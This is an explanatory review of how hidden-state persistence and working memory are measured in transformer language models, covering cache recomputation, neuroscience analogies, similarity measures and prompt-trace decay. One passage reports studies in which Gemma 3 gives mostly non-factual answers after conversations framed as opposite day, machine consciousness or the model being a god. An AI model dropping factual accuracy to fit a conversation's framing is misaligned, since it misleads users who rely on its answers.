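# Hidden-State Persistence in Language Models: How It Is Measured and What It Shows About Working Memory

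## Where a language model can keep information between tokens

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, and uses them to pick the token. Hidden-state persistence is the survival of information in those activations over several tokens. Researchers measure it partly for practical reasons, because an instruction at the start of a long conversation is only useful if it still affects the model a thousand words later. They also measure it to study whether language models have something like working memory, which is psychologists' term for people's ability to hold a few items in mind for a short time and work on them. Researchers disagree over whether anything inside a language model deserves that name.

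Most current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. How a transformer produces a token determines where it can keep information.

### One generation step

*On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) describes the computation using GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model, as the running example. GPT-2-small has 12 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a context window of 1,024 tokens, which is the most it can take in at once.

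Suppose the text so far has $n$ tokens. The model looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds a second learned vector for the token's position. This is the embedding. It gives a table with one row per token,

$$H^{(0)} = U W_e + P W_p,$$

where $U$ picks the right rows from the token vectors $W_e$ and $P$ picks the right rows from the position vectors $W_p$.

The 12 layers then work on this table in turn. Each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), and each of these adds its output to what was there before. Leaving out a rescaling of the rows before each part, layer $\ell$ computes

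$$\tilde H^{(\ell)} = H^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attention}(H^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad H^{(\ell)} = \tilde H^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde H^{(\ell)}).$$

Since each layer only adds to its input, each position has one running vector that all the layers share. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. A hidden state is the vector at one token position and one layer, which is one row of one of these tables.

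The MLP treats each row separately. Only attention moves information from one position to another, and it does so with three further vectors that it computes from each row: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at position $i$ and all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64})}{\sum_{p \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_p/\sqrt{64})}.$$

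Later positions get a weight of exactly zero, a rule called the causal mask. Each layer of GPT-2-small computes attention in 12 parallel "heads", whose vectors have 64 numbers each.

After the last layer, the model uses only the final row to compute a score for each of the 50,257 tokens. The software converts the scores to probabilities and either samples a token from them or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). It appends the new token to the text, and the next step begins with $n+1$ tokens.

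To avoid repeating the work for the first $n$ tokens at the next step, the software saves the keys and values of every position in a key-value cache. It then runs the layers for only the new token, whose queries attend to the saved keys and values, and adds the new token's keys and values to the cache.

### Three places to keep something

A language model can keep information in the written text, the key-value cache, or the hidden state at the current position. The three differ greatly in size and in how long they last.

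Each token of text in GPT-2-small carries at most about 15.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of its vocabulary size, 50,257), and every later step can read it until it falls out of the context window. The key-value cache is far bigger. GPT-2-small stores a key and a value for each head in each layer, which makes 18,432 numbers per token. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3-4B, a more recent Google model with four billion parameters.

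The hidden state at the current position lasts for one step only. When the model moves on, the new row starts from the embedding of the token just drawn, and nothing copies the previous row's final vector into it. Some of what the model computed is lost to later tokens for this reason. The keys and values of a layer come from the hidden state that enters that layer, so the output of the last layer never gets into any key or value. It can influence the future only through the one token that the software draws from it. A result that first appears in the output of layer 8 is in a similar position: later tokens can pick it up at layer 9 and above, and if the model needs it in its early layers it has to write it out. (Recurrent and looped models relax this restriction by carrying a hidden state forward.)

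The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) groups attention and hidden states together as implicit memory, which the software typically discards when a run ends.

### Deleting the cache and computing it again

The cache is large, and in one sense it can hold information that the model has not written down. But without outside edits, and aside from numerical error, the cache is a deterministic function of the weights and the tokens so far.

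Pakniyat proves this layer by layer. Row $i$ of the first table depends only on token $i$ and its position, so adding a token at the end doesn't change the old rows. If the old rows entering a layer are unchanged, so are their queries, keys and values, because the layer computes these row by row. The causal mask gives the new token zero weight in every old row, so attention adds the same amounts to those rows as before, and the MLP processes each row separately. The old rows therefore leave the layer unchanged, and the same argument applies to the next layer. Hence the keys and values at position $i$ depend only on tokens $1$ to $i$ and the model's weights.

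Random sampling does not change this. The only random part of a generation step is the choice of token, which is then added to the text. Two runs with the same weights and the same text therefore have the same cache, however the tokens were chosen.

Qasim and colleagues tested the claim directly. They generated 30 tokens with greedy decoding on six models of between 135 million and 4 billion parameters, once with the ordinary cache and once with no cache, reprocessing the whole sequence at every step. All 30 tokens matched on all six models, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. The test was short and the models were small, but the proof does not depend on output length or model size. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) ran passages of background text through a model, saved the cache, and loaded it in front of a question instead of putting the passages in the prompt.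 The two methods gave the same outputs on all 700 questions, 500 with Qwen3-8B and 200 with Llama-3.1-8B. The formatting had to match exactly, including the markers that open a system message. When he left those out, accuracy fell by about six percentage points, as expected, since different text gives a different cache.

One failed recomputation in the work of Qasim and colleagues is not a counterexample, because the error was in tracking positions and masks, which the text also determines. In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens. A simple recomputation that ignored the window lowered the model's score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. The same model reproduced all 30 tokens when it reran the sequence under its normal rules.

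Numerical error is a more serious complication. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and cached and uncached runs add numbers in different orders. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two on school mathematics problems with three models in FP16, a 16-bit number format. The texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs. When they switched to the more precise 32-bit format, on 600 problems per model, no tokens changed, which is good evidence that rounding was the cause. The size of the FP16 effect is much less certain. The average divergence between the two sets of token probabilities is more than 10 in one of their tables and about 0.11 in another. Pustovit also ran his models in FP16 and saw no differences, so divergence in every case may depend heavily on the particular setup. Rounding adds no facts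 about the world to the cache, but anyone who compares hidden states between two runs should keep the number format and the method of computation the same.

The cache stores the results of earlier computation, which are determined by the text and the weights. These results can include information that the text doesn't state. For example, a prompt containing two large numbers determines their product, and a model could in principle compute that product at one token and leave it in the cache for a later one. The cache can also retain information from text that is no longer in the context window. If the software drops the oldest tokens but keeps the remaining cache entries, those entries still reflect the dropped tokens, because the model computed the entries while those tokens were in the window. Rebuilding such a cache requires the whole history, including the dropped tokens.

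The proof does not cover edited activations, because it assumes that the model computed every number in the cache from the text. If a researcher adds a vector to some of the stored values, that vector is an additional input that the text and weights do not determine. Pustovit did this with a vector representing careful as opposed to sloppy programming, and the models then wrote code with more error handling. He asserts, but does not prove, that no text could have produced the edited cache. Even if he is wrong, recomputing the cache from the text of that run would erase the edit, which is enough to make it an exception.

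### The cache as an internal state

Pakniyat draws what sounds like the opposite moral. He objects to treating the cache as a mere trick for speed and calls it an exact internal state, in the sense that the word has in systems theory. There, a state is whatever one needs to know about a system's past in order to work out its future, given the inputs still to come. Writing $X_n$ for the cache after $n$ tokens, $w$ for the next token and $z$ for the scores that follow, he shows that

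$$X_{n+1} = \varphi(X_n, w), \qquad z = \eta(X_n, w)$$

for two fixed functions $\varphi$ and $\eta$. With the cache in hand, the model has no further need of the earlier text.

This is compatible with everything above, and Pakniyat's own notation makes that plain, since he writes the cache as $X_n(s)$, a function of the token string $s$. A state does not have to contain anything that the past inputs leave open. The running total on an adding machine is a state in this sense, although the paper roll of entries fixes it completely. A transformer has several such summaries. The text is one and the cache is another. The hidden states of all positions at any one layer are a third, which Qasim and colleagues illustrated by patching, that is, by copying internal states from one run into another. They took the hidden states from a question about the capital of Australia and put them into a run on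 a question about France, and the model answered "Canberra" at whichever layer they did it. (This follows almost by construction, so it is a check on the theory more than a discovery.)

Pakniyat goes too far when he calls the cache a "minimal sufficient statistic". The cache is sufficient but not minimal, because it stores 18,432 numbers for each token, while two bytes are enough to record which of the 50,257 possible tokens it was.

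We therefore can't tell whether a model has a memory from the fact that its inputs determine its state. The state of a recurrent network is also a function of its inputs so far, and researchers generally agree that recurrent networks remember things. The answer depends on what the stored state holds and how the model uses it, and psychology has stricter terms for describing both.

### Working memory in people and monkeys

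Psychologists use "working memory" to mean more than a short-term store. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch developed their influential model in the 1970s by asking what short-term memory is for. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) describes their experiments, in which volunteers kept irrelevant items in mind while they reasoned, read prose or learned lists of words. Performance on all three tasks fell moderately when the items filled the volunteers' memory span, and little or not at all when there were far fewer items. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that the short-term store is one part of a larger system, and that the rest is a "central executive" of limited capacity that directs attention and control. The current model has separate stores for speech-based material and for visual and spatial material, and an "episodic buffer" that binds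 different kinds of items together.

*How Prediction Based on Sequence Detection in the Cerebellum* cites a simpler definition by Nelson Cowan, in which working memory is the limited material that a person can keep in mind and draw on for mental work. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* cites George Miller's estimate that it holds seven chunks, give or take two, and Cowan's later estimate of four, give or take one. Without rehearsal, the contents last about 15 to 20 seconds. Hitch and colleagues consider it unresolved whether they fade with time or are lost through interference from other material.

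Neuroscientists disagree about how the brain holds items in working memory. In the older view, neurons that respond to an item keep firing until the item is needed. In the rival view, called activity-silent storage, the item temporarily changes the connections between neurons, and the neurons can stop firing. *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex* describes a model of this kind by Mongillo and colleagues, in which a uniform input to the network is enough to retrieve the item because the changed connections shape the network's response.

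The evidence is mixed on whether the brain holds working memory in continuous firing. Panichello, Jonikaitis and colleagues (2024), in *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*, recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in the prefrontal cortex of three monkeys as they remembered for about 1.5 seconds where a brief cue had appeared. On single trials, the neurons switched between "On" states of about 190 milliseconds and "Off" states of about 150 milliseconds, in which firing fell to its resting level and the location could no longer be decoded from it. Yet during Off states, which neurons tended to fire in close succession still depended on the cue, as would be expected if the connections between neurons held a trace of it. Mozumder, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance*, found in two other monkeys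 that firing summed over the whole population persisted through single trials, with no more silent gaps than expected by chance. They also saw the information in the firing rise and fall, so the disagreement is mostly over whether activity ever really stops.

The distinction between persistent firing and activity-silent storage has an analogy in transformers. A model could represent an item again in the hidden state of every new token, which would resemble persistent firing. Or the item could stay in the cache at the position where it first appeared, leaving no trace in later hidden states until a query matches its key. This would resemble activity-silent storage, except that a cache entry does not decay. Failing to find the item in the hidden states in between therefore shows very little about whether the model can still use it.

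### Four tests, and a disagreement about the context

Taken together, this literature suggests four tests for a language model.

1. The information outlasts its input. In the monkey experiments the cue has been off the screen for more than a second when the animal has to act on it.
2. It causes later behaviour. An experimenter may be able to decode something from a model's activations that has no effect on what the model writes, so one has to change the information and see the output change with it.
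3. The system can update it selectively, replacing or favouring one item without disturbing the rest at random. Hitch and colleagues report that when people expected a larger reward for one item in a series, they remembered it better and the others worse, while the total stayed about the same.
4. It shows limits of capacity or interference. This may seem an odd thing to ask for, since it is a weakness. But a spreadsheet passes the other three, and it is the pattern of failures that ties a store to what psychologists have studied.

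Transformers don't fit the updating test well. They add new keys and values without changing the old ones, so a model that has learned that a door is now shut still has the entry from when it was open. Any selective updating has to come from which entries later tokens attend to, or from new entries that outweigh the old. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a survey that compares the context window to working memory, says that new input easily overwrites the window's contents. A standard transformer doesn't overwrite entries within its window, though it may behave as if it did.

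The requirement that information outlast its input is harder to apply to a transformer, because the input normally remains available. Some researchers still count this as working memory. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) treats the model as the central executive and the context window as the buffer. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) rejects this view, describing the ordinary window as a passive, read-only buffer. It argues that a model has no explicit means of selecting, sustaining or transforming what is in the window, so engineers have to build a working memory around it.

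If text that is still visible counts as memory, almost any transformer passes the first test by attending to its prompt, much as a person might "remember" a telephone number by reading it off a piece of paper. Otherwise, the experimenter has to find something that the model worked out from the text and kept without writing it down, or remove the model's access to the text and test what it retains.

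## Comparing hidden states over time: similarity and subspace drift

The most direct way to look for persistence is to record a model's hidden states at successive generation steps and measure how much they change. The same recording can look almost perfectly stable by one measure and completely changed by another, because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions and the information that matters may occupy very few of them.

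### Four measures and two small examples

The problem appears even in two dimensions. Suppose a model stores a single bit, +1 or −1, in a hidden state made up of two numbers.

In the flipped-bit example, the state is (10, 1) at one step and (10, −1) at a later one. The first number is a constant that carries no information, and the second holds the bit, which has flipped from +1 to −1. In the moved-bit example, the state is (1, 0) at one step and (0, 1) at a later one. The bit is still +1, but it is now stored in the second number instead of the first.

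Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two states:

$$\cos(h_s, h_t) = \frac{h_s \cdot h_t}{\|h_s\|\,\|h_t\|}.$$

The cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98, for the flipped bit, even though the only thing the model stored has reversed. It is 0 for the moved bit, even though anyone who knows where the bit is stored at each step can still read it. Subtracting the average state over many runs removes the constant 10 and lowers the flipped bit's cosine to −1, but does not help with the moved bit. Cosine similarity also ignores the lengths of the vectors.

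Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, compares two sets of states instead of two single states. One runs the model on $n$ prompts, records the states at steps $s$ and $t$, and makes a table of dot products between prompts for each step: $K_{ij} = h_s^{(i)} \cdot h_s^{(j)}$ and $L_{ij} = h_t^{(i)} \cdot h_t^{(j)}$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\,\mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

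where $H$ subtracts the averages. CKA is 1 if the same prompts are close together and far apart at both steps. It ignores rotations, reflections and overall changes of scale, so it is 1 in both examples, provided the bit flips or moves in every run. Directions with high variance also dominate it, and a small but important distinction may barely register.

Averaging can also distort CKA. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) had Qwen3-14B imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions, then used CKA to compare its hidden states with an image model's representations of the real pictures. Averaging the states over 128 generated tokens gave better alignment than the state at any single token, which they take as a sign that the information is spread over many positions. But averaging also raised alignment when they shuffled the captions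 and pictures so that they no longer matched, so at least some of the gain has nothing to do with meaning. Their comparison of averaged states from generated tokens (0.41) and from the prompt (0.18) is more convincing, because both sides are averaged.

Principal angles compare subspaces, such as the directions along which states vary most at each step. If the columns of $Q_s$ and $Q_t$ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the angles come from the singular values of their product:

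$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(Q_s^{\top} Q_t).$$

Small principal angles mean little subspace drift. The angle is 0° for the flipped bit, whose states vary along the second axis at both steps, and 90° for the moved bit. Principal angles don't depend on where the states lie within each subspace, so everything stored there could change while the angles stay the same. They do depend on how many directions the researcher keeps. Large angles are also normal in high dimensions. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space lies about 87° from any fixed 12-dimensional subspace.

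Cross-temporal decoding asks about a specific piece of information. One trains a linear probe (a simple classifier) to read it from the states at step $s$, and tests the same probe on the states at step $t$. If $w_s$ and $c_s$ are the probe's weights and offset and $y^{(i)}$ is the right answer for run $i$, its accuracy is

$$A(s,t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathrm{sign}(w_s \cdot h_t^{(i)} + c_s) = y^{(i)}\right].$$

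Doing this for every pair of steps gives a square table of accuracies. High accuracy on the diagonal, where $s = t$, means a probe can find the information at each step, while high accuracy off the diagonal means the information is encoded in the same way across steps. The measure misses any information that the probe was not trained to read or that a linear probe cannot find.

The table below gives the results for both examples, assuming half the runs start with each value of the bit and all runs change in the same way.

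| Measure | Flipped bit | Moved bit |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 |
| Principal angle | 0° | 90° |
| Old probe's accuracy for the original bit | 0% | 50% |
| New probe's accuracy for the original bit | 100% | 100% |

An accuracy of 0% is ambiguous. The model may have updated the bit, in which case the old probe correctly reads the new value, or it may have kept the bit's value but reversed its encoding. The hidden states alone can't distinguish these cases, so one has to look at what the model does next.

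### Stable and changing codes in the brain

Cross-temporal decoding comes from neuroscience, where the state is the activity of many neurons at once. *Beyond the brain-computer interface* explains that researchers call a neural code stable if a decoder trained on activity from one time point works at all the others, and dynamic if it does not.

*Neuronal population coding of perceived and memorized visual features* reports a mostly stable code in the lateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The researchers trained a decoder on each 40-millisecond window of activity to read the direction the animal was seeing or remembering. From 240 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared until the end of the delay, nearly every decoder also did better than chance in all the other windows. But many were less accurate in other windows than in their own, so the code was not completely fixed.

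In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, four monkeys had to remember a location and then look towards it. The population code changed while they took in the cue, encoded it and responded, but the geometry of the representation (which locations had similar activity patterns) stayed the same throughout. This resembles the example of the moved bit, where CKA is 1 and the old probe fails.

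Memory can work well even when its code changes over time. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* uses mathematical analysis and simulated networks to argue that changing codes arise naturally when a network loads information in the way that best maintains it for later, and confirms one prediction of the theory in monkey recordings. Neurons that receive a changing code may also have no difficulty following it. According to *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex*, a smell sets off a sequence of different activity patterns in locusts, and the neurons that receive these patterns respond most strongly while the patterns are changing most.

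Two differences matter when applying the method to a transformer. A monkey sees little that is new during the delay, whereas a language model receives a new token at every step and has to represent it. A transformer also processes every position with the same weights. A later layer can use a piece of information more easily if it is encoded in the same directions each time, so one might expect fairly stable codes even in a model that recomputes everything from its cache.

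### A probe that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, carried out what amounts to cross-temporal decoding over several turns of dialogue. They trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The probe used the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". They then put conversations in front of the questions and computed a margin,

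$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score for an answer $a_i$ to question $q_i$, and plus and minus mark the factual and non-factual answers. A negative margin means that the probe favours the false answers.

A short exchange declaring it "opposite day" made the margin negative. This could be because the probe had learned to identify the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on data that included opposite-day examples, so that it had to identify the factual answer whether or not it was opposite day.

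The second probe also reversed in two conversations, but only for questions on the conversation's topic, where its margin became negative. Its margin for general science questions stayed positive. One conversation was about whether the model is conscious, and in the other the model went from discussing the spiritual power of chakras to describing itself as a god. The model's accuracy changed in a similar way, falling from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions and from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

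This makes the flipped bit less ambiguous. If the model had reversed its whole code for factuality, the answers to the general questions should have reversed too. More likely, the code stayed the same and the answers about consciousness and chakras moved to the other side of it. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the movement as role-play rather than a change of belief. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin shifted back and forth as the speaker changed, but a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it.

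One result suggests the opposite. Adding the same vector to the hidden states before the model answered could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. But the researchers added the vector at different token positions from the ones they had probed, so neither set of results directly supports or contradicts the other. They also tested few conversations. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. For Qwen3-14B, they could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because that model didn't answer the subtler questions reliably even without a conversation.

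The influence of the text lasted through the conversation, but these results don't show that any one hidden state did, since the model computed the state at "Yes" or "No" afresh each time.

A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from its hidden states. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) studied texts that switch between English and German on a regular schedule. In all ten pretrained models, the probabilities of English and German continuations depended on the position in the schedule, even after allowing for how recently each language had appeared. The hidden states also contained a decodable timer for the switching. But moving the states from timer value 1 to value 2 did not consistently change the probabilities more than an equally large move along a different timer's direction. The models tracked the schedule,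 but they may not have used the decodable timer to do so.

### Slow and fast components

Researchers can try to separate a part of the hidden state that changes slowly from a part that changes with every token, rather than measure the stability of the whole state. Neuroscientists have found a similar division between neurons. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* (Cavanagh, Towers et al., 2018) found the strongest memory signals in ventrolateral prefrontal neurons whose activity was naturally more stable over time.

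For language models, much of this work builds on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or "features", from a large learned dictionary. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priors in Time* that the usual training objective treats the features at one token as unrelated to those at the next. But they found that up to 80% of the variance in real hidden states at one position could be expressed through the states of the previous 500 tokens. The states also took up more dimensions later in a text, which complicates comparing subspaces of a fixed size at early and late positions.

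Their alternative, temporal feature analysis, splits each hidden state in two:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}.$$

A learned attention layer computes the predictable part $x_{p,t}$ from earlier states. The novel part $x_{n,t}$ is a sparse description of what remains. The method was trained on Gemma-2-2B's states over a billion tokens.

The predictable part made up 74% to 81% of the reconstructed vector by length, but on its own explained only 11% to 17% of the variance. The novel part made up 20% to 26% by length and explained about 65%. Much as with the flipped bit, a large component changes little and a small one accounts for most of the change. A high cosine similarity between successive states of such a model would mostly reflect the large component.

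To check that the predictable part was slow, Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform to divide the original states into a slow half and a fast half with equal energy. The predictable part had a CKA of 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half. For the novel part, the values were almost exactly reversed. Ordinary sparse autoencoders were closer to the fast half, with a CKA of 0.54, than to the slow half, with about 0.36.

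The slow part also followed the content of the text. In 50 artificial stories with clear event boundaries, it was much more similar between tokens from the same event than between those from different events. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, it linked the words according to the correct reading, while ordinary autoencoders tended to follow the misleading one.

Two other methods train for slowness more directly. One, *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), trains one group of features to be similar at adjacent tokens and different between unrelated texts, and leaves the rest unconstrained. The constrained features captured meaning and context, while the others captured syntax. The constrained features are smooth because the training rewards smoothness, but it is informative that they also describe the subject of the text.

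*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale and a state that accumulates the feature's activations over time. With Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the states of the slowest 1% of features separated exam questions from five subjects more clearly than the model's own hidden states did, without any subject labels in training. This result is limited as evidence about the model's memory, because the autoencoder accumulates the activations and holds the resulting record. The researchers say that adding up activations over time turns weak local signals into a representation of the whole sequence.

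A similar caution applies to temporal feature analysis, because a hidden state can be predictable from earlier ones even if the model carried nothing over from them. A model reading a story about a harbour can work out the setting again from the cache at every token, and the resulting states will resemble each other. The slow component is good evidence that the model represents the same content repeatedly, much as in persistent firing, but it doesn't show how the content gets from one step to the next.

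### Replacing the current state with the previous one

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, goes beyond measuring change and interferes with the part that changes. The work starts from the token that the model is about to predict. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state. Guda splits a hidden state into four parts at right angles to one another,

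$$h = h_P + h_D + h_S + h_F.$$

$P$ is the part along the predicted token's output vector. $D$ covers the 2 to 12 directions in which the remainder differs most between prompts, and $S$ covers the next 4 to 16. $F$ is everything else, which is more than 99% of the dimensions.

The geometric measurements cover eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with one-word answers, $D$ had an effective dimension of about 4 in the ten instruction-tuned models, regardless of hidden-state width. Guda also reports that the output vector of the predicted token lies about 84° to 87° from the main directions of variance, and suggests that models keep their predictions separate from other computation. However, a random direction would give angles of about this size, which weakens the evidence.

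In the ten instruction-tuned models, Guda then scrambled one part of the state at every generation step, about 70% of the way through the layers. Counting the first generated token as token 0, the output first differed from the normal text at token 1.2 on average with $D$ scrambled, 5.6 with $S$ scrambled, and 6.5 with the highest-variance directions within $F$ scrambled. Scrambling $D$ also changed the type of response in 42% of outputs, for example from a story to advice, compared with 9% for $S$.

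Scrambling $D$ is probably a larger disturbance than scrambling $S$, because $D$ has more variance by construction. A smaller disturbance may take longer to change the choice between two likely tokens, which could explain why the output diverges later when $S$ is scrambled. Consistent with this explanation, scrambling 12 random directions had the weakest effect and the latest divergence. The delay is therefore not enough to conclude that $S$ holds information for use several tokens later.

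A separate experiment by Guda helps show whether cosine similarity loses much by ignoring length. Guda changed $F$ at an early layer, once per output. Halving its length left 38.8% of outputs identical. Shuffling its coordinates and randomly reversing their signs, which changes its direction but not its length, left only 6.1% identical. The comparison is uneven because the second change typically moves the vector nearly three times as far as the first. But Guda cites a study by Vardhan and Sai Teja that matched the sizes of the two kinds of change and also found that direction matters more.

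For persistence, the important step is a second split, this time of $F$ over the course of a generated text:

$$F_t = \bar F + (F_t - \bar F), \qquad \bar F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_t.$$

The static part $\bar F$ made up 30% to 82% of the energy (squared length) of $F$, depending on the model. Gemma 27B and the two GPT-OSS models were at the high end, and Llama 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 70B were at the low end.

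Guda suggests that the static part may be the context the model has accumulated, and the changing part its update at each token, but the percentages don't show this. The method removes the average over prompts before it chooses the directions for $D$ and $S$, so most of that average ends up in $F$. Some of the static part could therefore be the same for every prompt, like the 10 in the flipped-bit example. Transformers are known to have a few very large activations that hardly vary with the input, as Guda notes elsewhere. To count as stored context, the static part would have to differ between prompts in a way that affects the output.

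In the main test, Guda replaced $F_t$ at each generation step with the previous step's value, $F_{t-1}$, again about 70% of the way through the layers. As a control, Guda put back the current value, which left the output unchanged. With the previous value, the outputs for every prompt in all ten models diverged from normal by token 1, the second generated token. On average, 19% had already diverged at token 0. Guda used 20 prompts for nine of the models and 84 for Gemma 9B. Guda also tried values from two, three and five steps earlier in two of the models, with the same result.

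This shows that each step needs its own state, which is a much weaker claim than that the state is a memory. A model that predicts each word only from the word immediately before it has no memory. Yet replacing its internal state with the one from the previous step would make it continue from the wrong word, and its output would go wrong immediately. The test would give the same result for this model as for Llama 70B. In a transformer, the state at one position serves to predict the next token, and $F$ makes up nearly all of that state, so after the replacement the later layers work largely from an outdated prediction.

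The failure is also consistent with something useful surviving from one step to the next. Guda replaced both the static and changing parts of $F$, and attributes the damage to the changing part because the static part hardly differs between steps. That is reasonable, but for the same reason the experiment barely disturbed the static part, which is the part most likely to hold something over time. Guda acknowledges that the experiment did not freeze the two parts separately. The replacement also affected more than the current state, because the layers above it computed keys and values from the altered states and stored them in the cache.

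In a follow-up, Guda scrambled the directions along which $F$ changes most from token to token. The output was incoherent in 92.3% of cases, compared with 4% to 9% after scrambling $D$, $S$ or the highest-variance directions within $F$. The fast-changing directions clearly matter for producing text, but it is harder to say how special they are, because Guda scrambled 64 of them in nine of the ten models, while the random control used only 12 directions.

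A test of memory would swap the static part of the hidden state between two runs with different prompts, leave the changing part alone, and check whether the output moved towards the other prompt. We would first want to know how much of the state depends on the prompt. This can't be measured from a single run, so we compare two runs that have different prompts followed by the same text. The difference between their hidden states is the prompt offset.

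## How quickly the trace of a prompt fades

Letting a model write a thousand tokens after each of two different prompts and then comparing its hidden states does not show how long the prompt itself affects them, because the two texts will have diverged by then. If one prompt mentions a red boat and the other a blue one, one story may drift towards a harbour and the other towards a storm. Each hidden state also depends on the words just before it, so the states would differ at token 1,000 even in a model that keeps nothing from its prompt.

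A shared continuation removes this problem. The experimenter feeds the model the same text after both prompts, written independently of either, instead of letting the model write its own. Apart from rounding error, any difference between the hidden states in the two runs must then come from the prompts.

### Timescales and integration windows

In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) applied a method from brain research to LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that carries a state of fixed size from word to word. Chien and Honey had earlier compared two groups of people who took in the same part of a story after different beginnings, and found that higher-order brain regions took longer to respond alike in both groups. For the LSTMs, the researchers took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* and replaced the first part of each with random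 passages from elsewhere in the novel. They then measured how many words into the unchanged second part the difference in each unit's activation fell by half. In the top layer of a word-level model, this took less than three words for about 70% of units and more than seven for about 13%. When a full stop separated the two parts, instead of a comma and "and", most units showed almost no trace of the first part.

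Chien and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Khandelwal and colleagues measured how far back context improves an LSTM's predictions. The LSTMs used about 200 tokens of context but were sensitive to exact word order only in the last 50.

Transformers can attend to any earlier token, so they need not have a limited range at all. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows to structure-yoked*, tested this by changing one word in a text and recording how much the activations changed at each later position. They call the resulting curve an integration window. In GPT-2, the effect of the changed word fell steeply with distance, and the best fit was a mixture of an exponential and a power law:

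$$\theta(\Delta) \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta},$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance in words. An exponential halves every fixed number of words, whereas a power law takes longer and longer to halve. The weight $c$ of the power law rose from about 0.11 in the first layer to 0.27 in the eleventh, and both components also fell more slowly in later layers, which therefore had longer windows. An untrained model weighted all its input evenly, so GPT-2 must have learned its windows from text.

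Liu and Ding (2025), in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers*, found a similar pattern in models' predictions. They compared a model's prediction from only the last few words of its input with its prediction from all 100 words. The difference shrank as a power law as they included more words, with a sharp drop once they included words from before the current sentence. Removing the punctuation mark at that boundary nearly eliminated the drop.

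These windows describe the influence of an average word in ordinary text. For an instruction at the start of a long conversation, the relevant measure is how the influence of one fixed piece of text changes as more text follows it.

### The prompt offset

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) directly measures how quickly the trace of a prompt fades. It is an October 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. The measurements cover small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and extend up to 2,048 tokens after the prompt.

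If $x$ and $x'$ are two prompts and $c$ is the shared continuation, the prompt offset at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ of the continuation is

$$\Delta_\ell(t;c) = h_\ell(x' \circ c,\, t) - h_\ell(x \circ c,\, t),$$

where $\circ$ means that one text follows the other. Xiang averages the hidden states over 16 neighbouring tokens to reduce noise.

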